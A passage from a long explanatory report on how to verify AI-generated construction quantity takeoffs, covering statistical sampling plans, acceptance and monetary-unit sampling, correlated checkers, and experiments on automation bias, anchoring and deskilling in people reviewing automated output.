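C(25,5) / C(29,5) = 53,130 / 118,755 ≈ 45%.

The chance of missing all four errors falls to 16% if the reviewer checks ten lines, and to 4% with 15. But a reviewer who checks ten lines has less than a 1% chance of finding all four, so finding one error is a reason to keep looking.

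Each line has a 5 in 29 chance, or 17%, of being in a random sample of five, whatever the size of its error. The sample is as likely to include Togal's stone, which differs by 13%, as its wall base, which differs by 79%. To have at least a 95% chance of including the wall base, the reviewer would have to check 28 of the 29 lines.

### What a clean sample supports

The reviewer does not know the error rate and has to infer it from a sample. Suppose 59 randomly chosen lines are all correct. If 5% of the lines in a very long list were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct lines would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. That is unlikely enough for the reviewer to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. In general, supporting an error rate below *p* at the same confidence level takes at least log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*) randomly chosen lines, all of them correct.

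| Error rate to rule out | Clean lines needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives this formula as the exact form of the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean results. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without the complication can claim only that its risk is below about 5%.

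The 95% means that if at least 5% of the lines are wrong, a sample of 59 will come out clean no more than one time in 20. It does not mean that a takeoff with a clean sample has a 95% chance of having fewer than 5% of its lines wrong, since that also depends on how reliable the tool is. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the same distinction in applying this bound to software that detects AI-written text.

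The required sample is somewhat smaller for a short list, because it covers a noticeable share of the lines. To rule out five or more errors in a 500-line takeoff, the reviewer needs 225 clean lines instead of 299, but 225 is still nearly half the list.

The reviewer also has to fix the sample size before starting. Suppose a reviewer checks 59 lines, finds one error, then checks another 34 and finds no more. One error in 93 lines supports an error rate below 5% only if the reviewer planned to check 93 from the start. A reviewer who would stop after 59 clean lines, but continue to 93 after finding an error, gives a bad takeoff two chances to pass. Under that rule, a takeoff with 5% of its lines wrong will pass about 7.5% of the time.

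A reviewer also needs a larger sample to make several claims at once. To say with 95% confidence that every one of ten trades has an error rate below 10%, the reviewer needs 51 error-free lines per trade, compared with 29 for a claim about a single trade.

### When the checker misses errors

All of these figures assume that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer catches only 70% of errors. The 59 clean lines then show only that the rate of errors the reviewer would catch is below 5%, so the true rate could be as high as 0.05 / 0.7, or about 7%. To get back to a 5% limit on the true rate, the reviewer needs 85 clean lines.

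A larger sample can make up for a detection rate of 70%, but not for a very low one. With a detection rate of 10%, finding no errors in 59 lines is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 50%. A reviewer who only repeats the arithmetic will not detect a wrong live load, however many lines they check.

An auditor can examine every transaction and still overlook a misstatement, because they chose the wrong test or didn't recognize the problem. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, calls this nonsampling risk.

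A reviewer with limited time may therefore have to choose between reading every line quickly and checking a few carefully. Suppose 20 of 500 lines are wrong. A reviewer who reads all 500 and catches 70% of the errors finds about 14 and leaves six. One who remeasures 100 random lines perfectly finds about four and leaves 16, but gets a much more reliable estimate of the error rate. The quick read is better for correcting this takeoff, but the careful sample gives a better basis for deciding whether to trust the tool.

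### Errors that recur and errors that happen once

Samples are good at revealing systematic error. Togal's figure was lower than the contractor's for 12 of the 15 areas at Utica. If high and low were equally likely, as with a coin toss, the chance of 12 or more low results would be

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 1.8%.

This is a one-sided sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, so one large error cannot dominate the result. The chance doubles to 3.5% if the reviewer would have been just as suspicious of 12 high results. The test assumes that the areas are independent, but areas in a building are not fully independent. A floor and the ceiling above it share the same walls, so one misplaced boundary can make both too small.

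Measuring five of the 15 areas would usually hint at a problem, because a random sample of five contains at least four low results 76% of the time. But five coin tosses give at least four tails 19% of the time, so the reviewer would need to measure more areas before attributing the low results to the software.

A wrong scale is easier to catch if the sample is drawn from the whole takeoff. Suppose a takeoff has 500 lines, 50 from each of ten sheets, and the software has misread the scale of one sheet. A random sample of 59 lines from the full list misses that sheet less than 1% of the time. A reviewer who picks one sheet and checks all 50 of its lines does nearly as much work but has only a 10% chance of picking the bad sheet. Lines from the same sheet tend to be right or wrong together, so checking all 50 provides little more evidence about scale than checking one. The paper on screening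 AI text gives the same warning about documents that share an author or a prompt.

Isolated errors are much harder to find. If one room among 400 has the wrong live load, a sample of 40 rooms has a 10% chance of including it. If one line in 500 is wrong, a sample of 59 has a 12% chance. The other 88% of the time, the reviewer finds no errors and can truthfully report that the error rate is probably below 5%. A rate below 5% still allows up to 24 wrong lines in 500, and the load on the lobby floor could be one of them.

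*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that AI laboratories use random audits to check whether staff still understand research that AI has largely produced. If understanding has failed for 25% of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. That is a small number of audits for three months of work, and it suits the proposal's aim of detecting a general loss of understanding. If only 1% of the work is affected, the same 17 audits have a 16% chance of finding at least one case.

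### Acceptance sampling

Factories face the same problem when they receive a batch of parts from a supplier. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks *n* randomly chosen parts and accepts the whole batch if no more than *c* are defective. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with a batch of 500. The buyer wants to accept 95% of batches with 5% defective parts and only 20% of batches with 15% defective parts. Checking 51 parts and accepting the batch if at most five are defective comes close to meeting both targets.

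The operating curve of a plan gives the chance of acceptance at each possible error rate. Here are five points on the curves for that plan and for the stricter rule of 59 clean lines, treating the batch as very large:

| True share of wrong lines | Accepted if all 59 are right | Accepted if at most 5 of 51 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | over 99% |
| 2% | 30% | over 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 96% |
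| 10% | 0.2% | 60% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 20% |

The strict rule rejects nearly half the takeoffs in which only 1% of lines are wrong, while the lenient rule accepts most takeoffs in which 10% are wrong. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Rejecting a good takeoff makes the estimator spend time on unnecessary checks, but the contractor or client bears most of the loss when a bad one passes.

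A larger sample reduces both risks but requires much more checking. To accept only 20% of batches in which 8% of parts are defective, rather than 15%, the inspector in the textbook example has to check 226 parts and accept at most 15 bad ones. Double sampling can reduce the number of checks. The inspector takes a small first sample, decides immediately if the result is very good or very bad, and takes a second sample only if the result is in between. For a batch of 1,000, a plan with up to two samples of 88 controls the risks about as well as a single sample of 134, and checks fewer parts on average. This avoids the problem of the reviewer who continued to 93 lines, because the calculation allows for the possible second sample in advance.

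Rejecting an AI takeoff normally means checking all of it. Statisticians call this rectifying inspection, and it limits the average share of errors that get through. If *P* is the chance of acceptance, the average share left is

*P* × *p* × (*N* − *n*) / *N*,

where *p* is the error rate and *N* the number of lines. For 500 lines and the strict 59-line rule, this is never more than about 0.55%, or fewer than three lines per takeoff, however bad the tool is. A good tool leaves few errors, and a bad one almost always triggers a full check. The work can be heavy. If 1% of lines are wrong, the reviewer checks an average of 256 lines per takeoff.

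However, the limit holds only if the full check finds every error. If checkers catch 70% of errors, a takeoff in which 20% of lines are wrong will almost certainly fail the sample, but the full check will still leave about 30 wrong lines. Under rectifying inspection, the quality of the full check can matter more than the size of the sample.

Under ISO 2859-1, the main international standard for this kind of inspection, inspectors check less after a run of good batches, and check more or stop relying on samples when quality gets worse. The current edition (ISO, 2026) covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. These adjustments work only over a long enough continuing series of batches, according to Standards Norway's national edition, *NS-ISO 2859-1* (2026). A firm that measures hundreds of similar houses with one tool could meet that condition, but a firm measuring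 a single hospital couldn't. A new version of the AI model should also restart the series, because the earlier results came from the old version.

### Choosing which lines to check

Purely random sampling doesn't use what the reviewer already knows about where errors are likely. Suppose a takeoff has 50 lines for awkward façades, 20% of which are wrong, and 450 simple lines, 1% of which are wrong, for a total of 14 or 15 errors. A random sample of 60 lines will include fewer than two of these errors on average. Checking all 50 façade lines and ten of the others takes the same effort and catches about ten errors.

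In stratified sampling, the reviewer sorts the lines into groups and checks a different share of each. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine an item individually when they can't justify the risk of leaving it out, for instance because a misstatement in it could exceed the total error they are willing to tolerate. They then sample from the rest. The reviewer should always check some of the "safe" lines, because the belief that they are safe may be only a guess.

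AI tools can help with the sorting if they report how confident they are in each answer. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured the benefit on six kinds of document work from financial services. To leave errors in no more than 1% of the output, reviewers without confidence scores had to check all of it. When the tools cited their sources and gave a confidence score for each item, reviewers had to check only 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. But the scores were only modestly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and they were almost useless for summaries of real filings. Three failures in 20 is also a lot for a method meant to make it safe to skip half the checking.

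A reviewer can guard against bad scores by adjusting the cut-off as errors appear. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose checking every output whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a small random share *γ* of the rest. An error in that random share raises the threshold sharply, so the reviewer checks more. An error below the threshold, where the reviewer was already checking everything, lowers it slightly. The aim is to let through a chosen share *α* of the tool's errors. The gap between the actual share and *α* is at most

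(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / (expected number of errors),

where *η* sets how far the threshold moves each time. The result holds even if the confidence scores are meaningless, although the reviewer then has to check far more. It does assume that the reviewer catches every error in the outputs they check.

The basic method suits a company that processes thousands of takeoffs, because the guarantee gets tighter as the number of errors in that formula grows. With *η* = 0.1 and *γ* = 5%, the numerator is 30. After 3,000 errors, the actual share is within one percentage point of the target. After 20 errors, about what a single large takeoff might contain, the limit is 150 percentage points, which is too wide to guarantee anything. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare and give a variant for such cases.

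None of these methods can find a line missing from the takeoff, because the reviewer samples only the lines already there. Auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts. Under the PCAOB standard, they start from another source, such as payments made after the year end, and trace those back to the accounts. A reviewer can similarly pick rooms, doors and structural details at random from the drawings and look for each one in the takeoff. This check matters because the general-purpose models in Handoff's test missed many items.

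### Sampling in proportion to money

A $200,000 line deserves more attention than a $200 line. Auditors make larger lines more likely to be checked by choosing dollars at random instead of lines. The late-1980s National Academies Press report *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented it to statisticians in 1963.

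Stringer needed his method because the usual formulas fail when errors are rare. If a sample contains no errors, its standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the auditor had checked everything. The formula can also fail when the sample contains a few errors. In one simulation in the report, 1% of items were overstated and the auditor sampled 100. The true total error was above the standard 95% interval 48.5% of the time, when it should have been about 2.5%.

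To use monetary-unit sampling on a $2 million estimate with 59 selections, the reviewer keeps a running total of the lines and, from a random starting point, selects the line where each 33,898th dollar falls. Any line worth more than $33,898 is certain to be in the sample. The $28,300 carpet line has an 83% chance of being selected, and a $5,000 line has a 15% chance. If all 59 selections are right, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the estimate is overstated by no more than 4.95%, or about $99,000.

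When a selected line is partly wrong, the Stringer bound raises the limit in proportion to the error. For example, if one selected line should have been 20% lower, the limit rises from 4.95% to about 5.5%, or $110,000. In simulations, the bound was at least as reliable as intended and often too cautious, but at the time nobody had proved that it always works.

The method assumes that errors are overstatements and that no line is overstated by more than its full value. That suits an auditor checking whether a company has exaggerated its assets, but a contractor preparing a bid usually worries about understatements. If a wrong scale shrinks the carpet line to about $7,100, as in the earlier bid example, its chance of selection falls from 83% to 21%. A line with a quantity of zero will never be selected. The missing $21,200 is also three times the value shown, so the assumption behind the limit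 no longer holds.

A contractor can avoid the selection problem by choosing lines based on their amounts in an earlier budget or on typical costs from similar buildings. The carpet would then keep its high chance of selection whatever the software measured. The contractor would still need to calculate the limit differently, because an understatement can be larger than the amount on the line.

When auditors find errors in a sample, they project them onto the whole set. The PCAOB standard gives an example in which an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the auditor projects $60,000 of overstatement and compares that with the tolerable amount. An estimator who found the same errors and corrected only those would probably leave about $57,000 of error in the other 950 lines.

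### Two checkers

Firms often have a second person check important work. If each of two checkers misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But errors that fool one competent person tend to fool another. If *ρ* is the correlation between their misses and each misses a share *m*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, both checkers miss 0.09 + 0.105 = 19.5% of errors. Out of 100 errors, the first checker finds 70. The second finds another 21 if the two checkers' misses are independent, but only about ten with this correlation.

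Engineers who study human error in nuclear power plants use an equivalent formula. A 1983 handbook set out five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite them as one equation. If the first action has failed, the second fails with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *k* is its ordinary failure rate and *a* is the degree of dependence. When both checkers have the same miss rate, *a* is the same as the correlation. For two checkers who each miss 30%, the handbook's levels give these results:

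| Dependence | Degree (*a*) | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 9% |
| Low | 5% | 10% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 12% |
| High | 50% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 30% |

The handbook gave no documented basis for these percentages and recommended revising them when data became available. More than forty years later, engineers still use them. Yang and Park estimated the dependence between eight pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator, and got values from about 20% to 100%. Those estimates are rough, since each comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and the lack of any pair with no double failures probably pushes them up. The students also performed the actions in sequence rather than checking each other's work. The study gives good reason to doubt that dependence is usually near zero, but it doesn't establish a figure for two people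 reviewing a takeoff.

Correlated misses also lead a firm to underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose two people check the same takeoff separately, each finds 70 errors, and 49 of those are on both lists. If their misses are independent, the estimated total is 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. Now suppose the takeoff has 100 errors and each checker still finds 70, but their misses have a correlation of 0.5. On average the two lists will share 59.5 errors, and the estimated total falls to about 82. Together the checkers will have found 80 or 81, so they will conclude that about two errors are left when there are 19 or 20.

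Asking an AI tool to check its own work is likely to produce strongly correlated misses. In Ahuja's tests, having the tool reread its output against the source more than doubled the time taken and did not detectably improve accuracy. A second person who reads the same printout in the same order may not add much either. An independent check, such as comparing the flooring total with the room schedule, should reduce the correlation, though it won't catch a room the architect left off both the plan and the schedule.

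### A plan for 500 lines

Suppose an AI tool has produced a 500-line takeoff from 20 sheets, for an estimate of $2 million. Some of its lines also feed the structural, cooling and electrical loads. The reviewer starts with the cheapest checks for systematic error. On each sheet, the reviewer compares one written dimension with the software's measurement, then compares the total floor area with the room schedule. The rest of the plan divides the lines by what an error would cost:

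| What to check | Number | How |
|---|---|---|
| Lines above $10,000 in the earlier budget | 40 | Remeasure each one separately |
| Other lines that feed a load calculation | 30 | Go back to the plans for span and room use, and to the code for the load |
| Remaining lines | 100 of 430, at random | Remeasure |
| Objects chosen at random from the drawings | 59 | Find each one in the takeoff |

The reviewer uses the earlier budget to pick the expensive lines, because a line that is far too small in the takeoff could have too low a price there to be picked. The reviewer uses the 59 objects to check for omissions. If the takeoff includes all of them, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it omits fewer than 5% of the objects on the drawings.

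Before the check begins, the firm decides what to do if the reviewer finds an error among the 430 ordinary lines. The reviewer first has to find the cause. If other lines could share it, such as a wrong scale or a symbol the software misidentifies, the reviewer corrects the cause, checks every line it could have affected, and draws a new random sample of 100. The firm should allow only one new sample, since each one gives a bad takeoff another chance to pass.

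If the error looks isolated, such as one mistyped quantity, the reviewer corrects it and checks another 50 lines. The takeoff passes only if those are all correct. If there are two or more isolated errors in total, the reviewer checks all the remaining lines.

Assume that the reviewer notices 70% of the errors in the lines checked, and that the errors are isolated. The plan then passes takeoffs at the following rates:

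| Share of the ordinary lines that are wrong | Chance that the takeoff passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 42% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | under 0.1% |

These figures are calculated for a list much longer than 430 lines, so the real chance of passing a takeoff in which 5% of the lines are wrong is somewhat lower.

When a takeoff passes at the first attempt, the reviewer has checked 170 lines, about a third of the list, plus the 20 sheets and the 59 objects. Suppose the 430 ordinary lines total $600,000, or about $1,400 each on average. If 5% of them are wrong and the takeoff passes anyway, about 21 lines worth some $30,000 contain errors. Even if all of those lines should have cost twice as much, the estimate would be about 1.5% too low. A contractor could cover that from the reserve for surprises.

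The plan does not rely on sampling for lines that feed a load, because the same calculation would give no reassurance about a beam. If the random sample includes a line classed as ordinary that does affect a load, the reviewer has sorted the lines wrongly and should go back through all 430 to look for others like it before checking any more quantities. If the takeoff fails, the full check should use a different method from the one that missed 30% of the errors in the sample. Otherwise, it will miss about 30% of the remaining errors.

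## Experiments on how people check automated work

The plan for checking a 500-line takeoff assumed that the reviewer notices 70% of the errors in the lines checked. Psychologists have measured how often people notice the mistakes of automated systems, first with students and pilots in flight simulators and more recently with people reviewing AI output. The rate depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In the largest recent experiment, people caught most errors they could see by comparing two numbers but missed most of those they could find only by applying a rule.

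None of the experiments described here tested licensed engineers or professional estimators on an AI-generated takeoff or load estimate. The results help predict which errors a signer will miss, but an engineering firm shouldn't copy the percentages into its own sampling plan.

### Students with an automated aid

*Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Each student also had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was fallible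 and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or map. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. The aid prevented many ordinary slips but introduced a smaller number of errors that people working alone hardly ever made.

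On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so too much faith in it doesn't fully explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors. In the report's table of correlations, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, although the report's text gives the opposite conclusion.

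Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier research and explained much of it through attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and a manual task competes with the automated one. People then look less at whatever seems to be running well, which is sensible only while it works. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

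An estimator on bid day is in much the same position as those students, because subcontractors keep sending prices and the takeoff looks finished. They might check the takeoff better on a morning with no other work to do.

### What a signature might do

Experiments on accountability come closest to testing how sign-off affects checking. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar flight simulation and held students accountable for different parts of their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who did not.

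In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in a modern cockpit and made some of them accountable for how they did. This had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and a careful pilot may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

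Both results make sense if holding people accountable helps those who did not already feel accountable. Students in a laboratory have nothing at stake until the experimenter adds something, while pilots already feel responsible because of their job. Engineers are probably more like the pilots. They already know they are responsible for what they seal, so adding another signature box to a form may change little.

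What the person is accountable for may matter more. Sealing an estimate makes an engineer accountable for its accuracy, the kind of accountability that helped the students, but a manager who asks about the deadline every day makes the same engineer accountable for speed. The delay before feedback matters too. An experimenter can review a student's performance the same afternoon, but an engineer may not learn for years, if ever, that the live load used for a lobby was wrong.

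### The errors people catch and the ones they accept

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment that looks more like checking a takeoff. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a crowdworking site and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure, supposedly from an AI, for one year and one category of emissions, and participants had to decide whether it was right. The researchers wrote the figures themselves so they could include the kinds of mistakes that real language models had made on similar tables.

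| Planted mistake | Share caught | A similar mistake in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 5,399 square feet of carpet entered as 5,939 |
| Correct figure for another year or category | About 77% | A quantity taken from the next row |
| Figure that breaks the rules on what counts | 31% | An office live load used for a lobby |

Anyone who compares the AI's figure with the right cell of the table can see the first two mistakes. In the third case, the figure may match a cell, and the checker has to know that it is the wrong one. The rules were printed on every screen, but most people still accepted the figure. They also rejected correct figures for the same reason. On a BlackBerry table, the AI's answer was right, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

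The 31% needs some caution. Only two of the ten tables had very low accuracy, and one was BlackBerry's, so the figure for rule errors probably comes from a single difficult table. The participants were also crowdworkers, not emissions accountants, and knew carbon accounting much less well than a structural engineer knows the live load for a lobby. Still, the order of difficulty is what one would expect for input errors in general, because the page looks the same whether the input is right or wrong.

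If a reviewer caught only 31% of such errors, they would have to check 192 lines without finding an error, instead of 59, to support a 5% limit on the error rate. A firm that measures how often its reviewers catch mistyped quantities would therefore greatly overestimate how often they catch wrong live loads.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group accepted more bad figures, presumably because accepting took one click and rejecting took some work. But they also rejected fewer good figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants showed no change in accuracy.

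Overall accuracy is a poor measure for an engineer because rejecting a correct quantity takes a few minutes of remeasuring, while accepting a wrong load can leave a floor a third too weak. Most takeoff software makes it easier to accept a line than to correct it, since correcting it means tracing the room again. A firm could equalize the effort by having the reviewer enter their own measurement for every line in the sample, whether or not the line is correct.

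Half the participants could win a bonus of 75 pence, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the top tenth for accuracy, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small, or people may have been trying hard already. Neither a larger bonus nor more effort would help with the rule errors, since people can't reliably apply a rule they don't understand.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI. Those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Skitka's students showed a similar pattern. Neither study assigned people their opinions, so the results are weak evidence that a firm could improve its checking by making staff more suspicious of the software.

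### How an AI's number pulls the checker's own

In many estimating checks, reviewers form their own figure and compare it with the software's, rather than just judging the software's figure right or wrong. The software's figure can influence theirs, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates that 28 pathology staff, including 25 pathologists, made with and without AI help. Each person first estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 tissue images unaided. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with the help of a working AI system that was accurate on about half of them. In each round, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

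The AI improved the pathologists' estimates on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with a limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Their second estimates tended to fall roughly halfway between their first estimates and the AI's.

That shift can change a decision that depends on a threshold. One DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so raising an estimate from 20% to 30% changes whether the sample qualifies. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been on the correct side of 25% followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, a pathologist followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI therefore led to more wrong decisions than it corrected, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average.

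It is hard to say how many of the 38 errors the AI caused. Pathologists give different answers when they repeat this kind of estimate, and nobody repeated it without the AI, so some correct estimates might have become wrong anyway. On the other hand, the 7% figure is a share of all 560 cases, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. The AI could not have overturned a correct judgement in those cases, so the risk in the remaining cases must be higher.

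The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. The AI overturned a correct judgement 19 times in 280 with a ten-second limit and 19 times in 280 without it. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, but with only 19 cases in each group and wide variation among them, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five. The full set of estimates provides better evidence. Across all of them, the pathologists moved closer to the AI's figure under the time limit, and the difference was statistically significant.

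The pathologists were more confident when they had the AI's help, and Rosbach and colleagues found that they relied on it more in the cases where they felt most confident. Their confidence was therefore not a sign of independent judgement. Similarly, a reviewer may feel confident in an AI takeoff partly because it agrees with their own judgement, which they have already moved towards it.

A quantity surveyor remeasuring an awkward façade faces a similar risk. Having already seen 589 square feet of stone on the screen, the surveyor may decide where the doubtful edges lie in a way that brings the total close to 589. Agreement within 3% is then weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

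### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are also more likely to miss things that appear rarely. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who seldom found one gave up sooner on each image.

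Suppose, for illustration, that the same rates applied to a reviewer who reads 10,000 lines from a takeoff program.

| Lines that are wrong | Errors before the check | Missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The new, better program still leaves fewer errors after review, even though reviewers catch 70% of its errors, compared with 84% of the old program's. A firm that measured its reviewers' detection rate on the old program would overestimate how well they check the new one.

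A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate automated aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People using the variable aid presumably kept seeing that it could fail. An AI tool that gets every window count right therefore gives its user little reason to check its door count carefully.

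Unlike people searching images for tools, an estimator reading a takeoff can go back to a line, knows from the drawings roughly what to expect, and may spend an hour on the job instead of a second or two. These differences should reduce the effect, but nobody in these studies measured by how much.

### Do professionals check better?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares 37 studies in which people used AI to analyse data or make decisions, to find out why studies of AI advice contradict each other. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their work. Many of the other studies gave people tasks with little context, or tested people who would never use the system in practice.

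That can be reconciled with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are affected too, because an expert may be less prone to the bias without being immune to it. The pathologists were doing a routine part of their job, and their estimates still moved about halfway towards the AI's. The more experienced among them relied on it somewhat less. Counting studies for and against is also a rough method, because a small study that finds no bias may have had too few participants to detect it.

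Kahn and colleagues compared people with professional training to people without it. In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly made some of the advice wrong. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

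On the easier images, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are of all the easier cases with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

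The cadets did better, but the study can't show that their training was the reason. They took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar, and they differed from the public in many other ways. They were also much better at the task itself, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public and about 50% for guessing. The researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but they measured it crudely, using only five practice images.

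The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, but this figure is probably much too high to show that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The study counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, so it seems to count someone whose first answer already agreed with the AI as having rejected the advice. If about half the advice was correct, 45% of all cases would be roughly nine in ten of the cases with correct advice. Cadets who were usually right on their own are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often.

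Civil engineering has at least one such experiment. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) had participants do a simulated bridge inspection by drone, either with an AI that was 80% accurate or with no AI. They tracked participants' gaze and biometric signs of attention and mental effort. Vigilance, depth of processing and the way participants scanned the images affected how well they inspected, and in each condition the researchers identified gaze patterns associated with missed information. They suggest that inspectors could use these patterns to improve.

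This is useful for tasks where the evidence is in the picture, such as finding a crack or noticing that the software has left a room unmarked. It would help less with a wrong live load, because an engineer can look at "50 psf" for several seconds and still accept it.

How well engineers and estimators check AI output depends largely on whether the task matches their usual work. An experienced structural engineer is used to choosing the live load for a lobby, and should be fairly resistant to a bad suggestion. Reading a long input file that an agent has written for an analysis program may be a poorer match, because even an expert who normally builds such models on screen has less practice at checking them in that form.

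### Skill after months of AI use

These experiments all test people over minutes or hours. A longer-term worry is that people who use AI every day lose the skill they need to check its work.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after.

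The study was observational. It compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients may have had fewer adenomas in the second period, or the doctors may have been busier. A fall of six percentage points in a few months is also surprisingly large for experienced specialists. It may reflect a change of habit more than a loss of skill, since doctors used to a highlighted screen may have searched less actively when nothing was highlighted.

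Either explanation would be a concern for the North Carolina rule that engineers must be able to reproduce AI output without AI. An engineer who could size a beam by hand in 2025 may be slower and less reliable at it after three years of letting software do it, and the guidelines don't require periodic tests. Junior staff may never acquire the skill at all. The colonoscopy study doesn't address that risk, because its doctors had all learned to work without AI.

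### Warnings, instructions and a second person

Skitka ran a second experiment, with 144 students, to find out what reduces these errors. Some students flew alone and others in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and another that they must. They told a third group to check and also taught them about automation bias. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

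| What the experimenters told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

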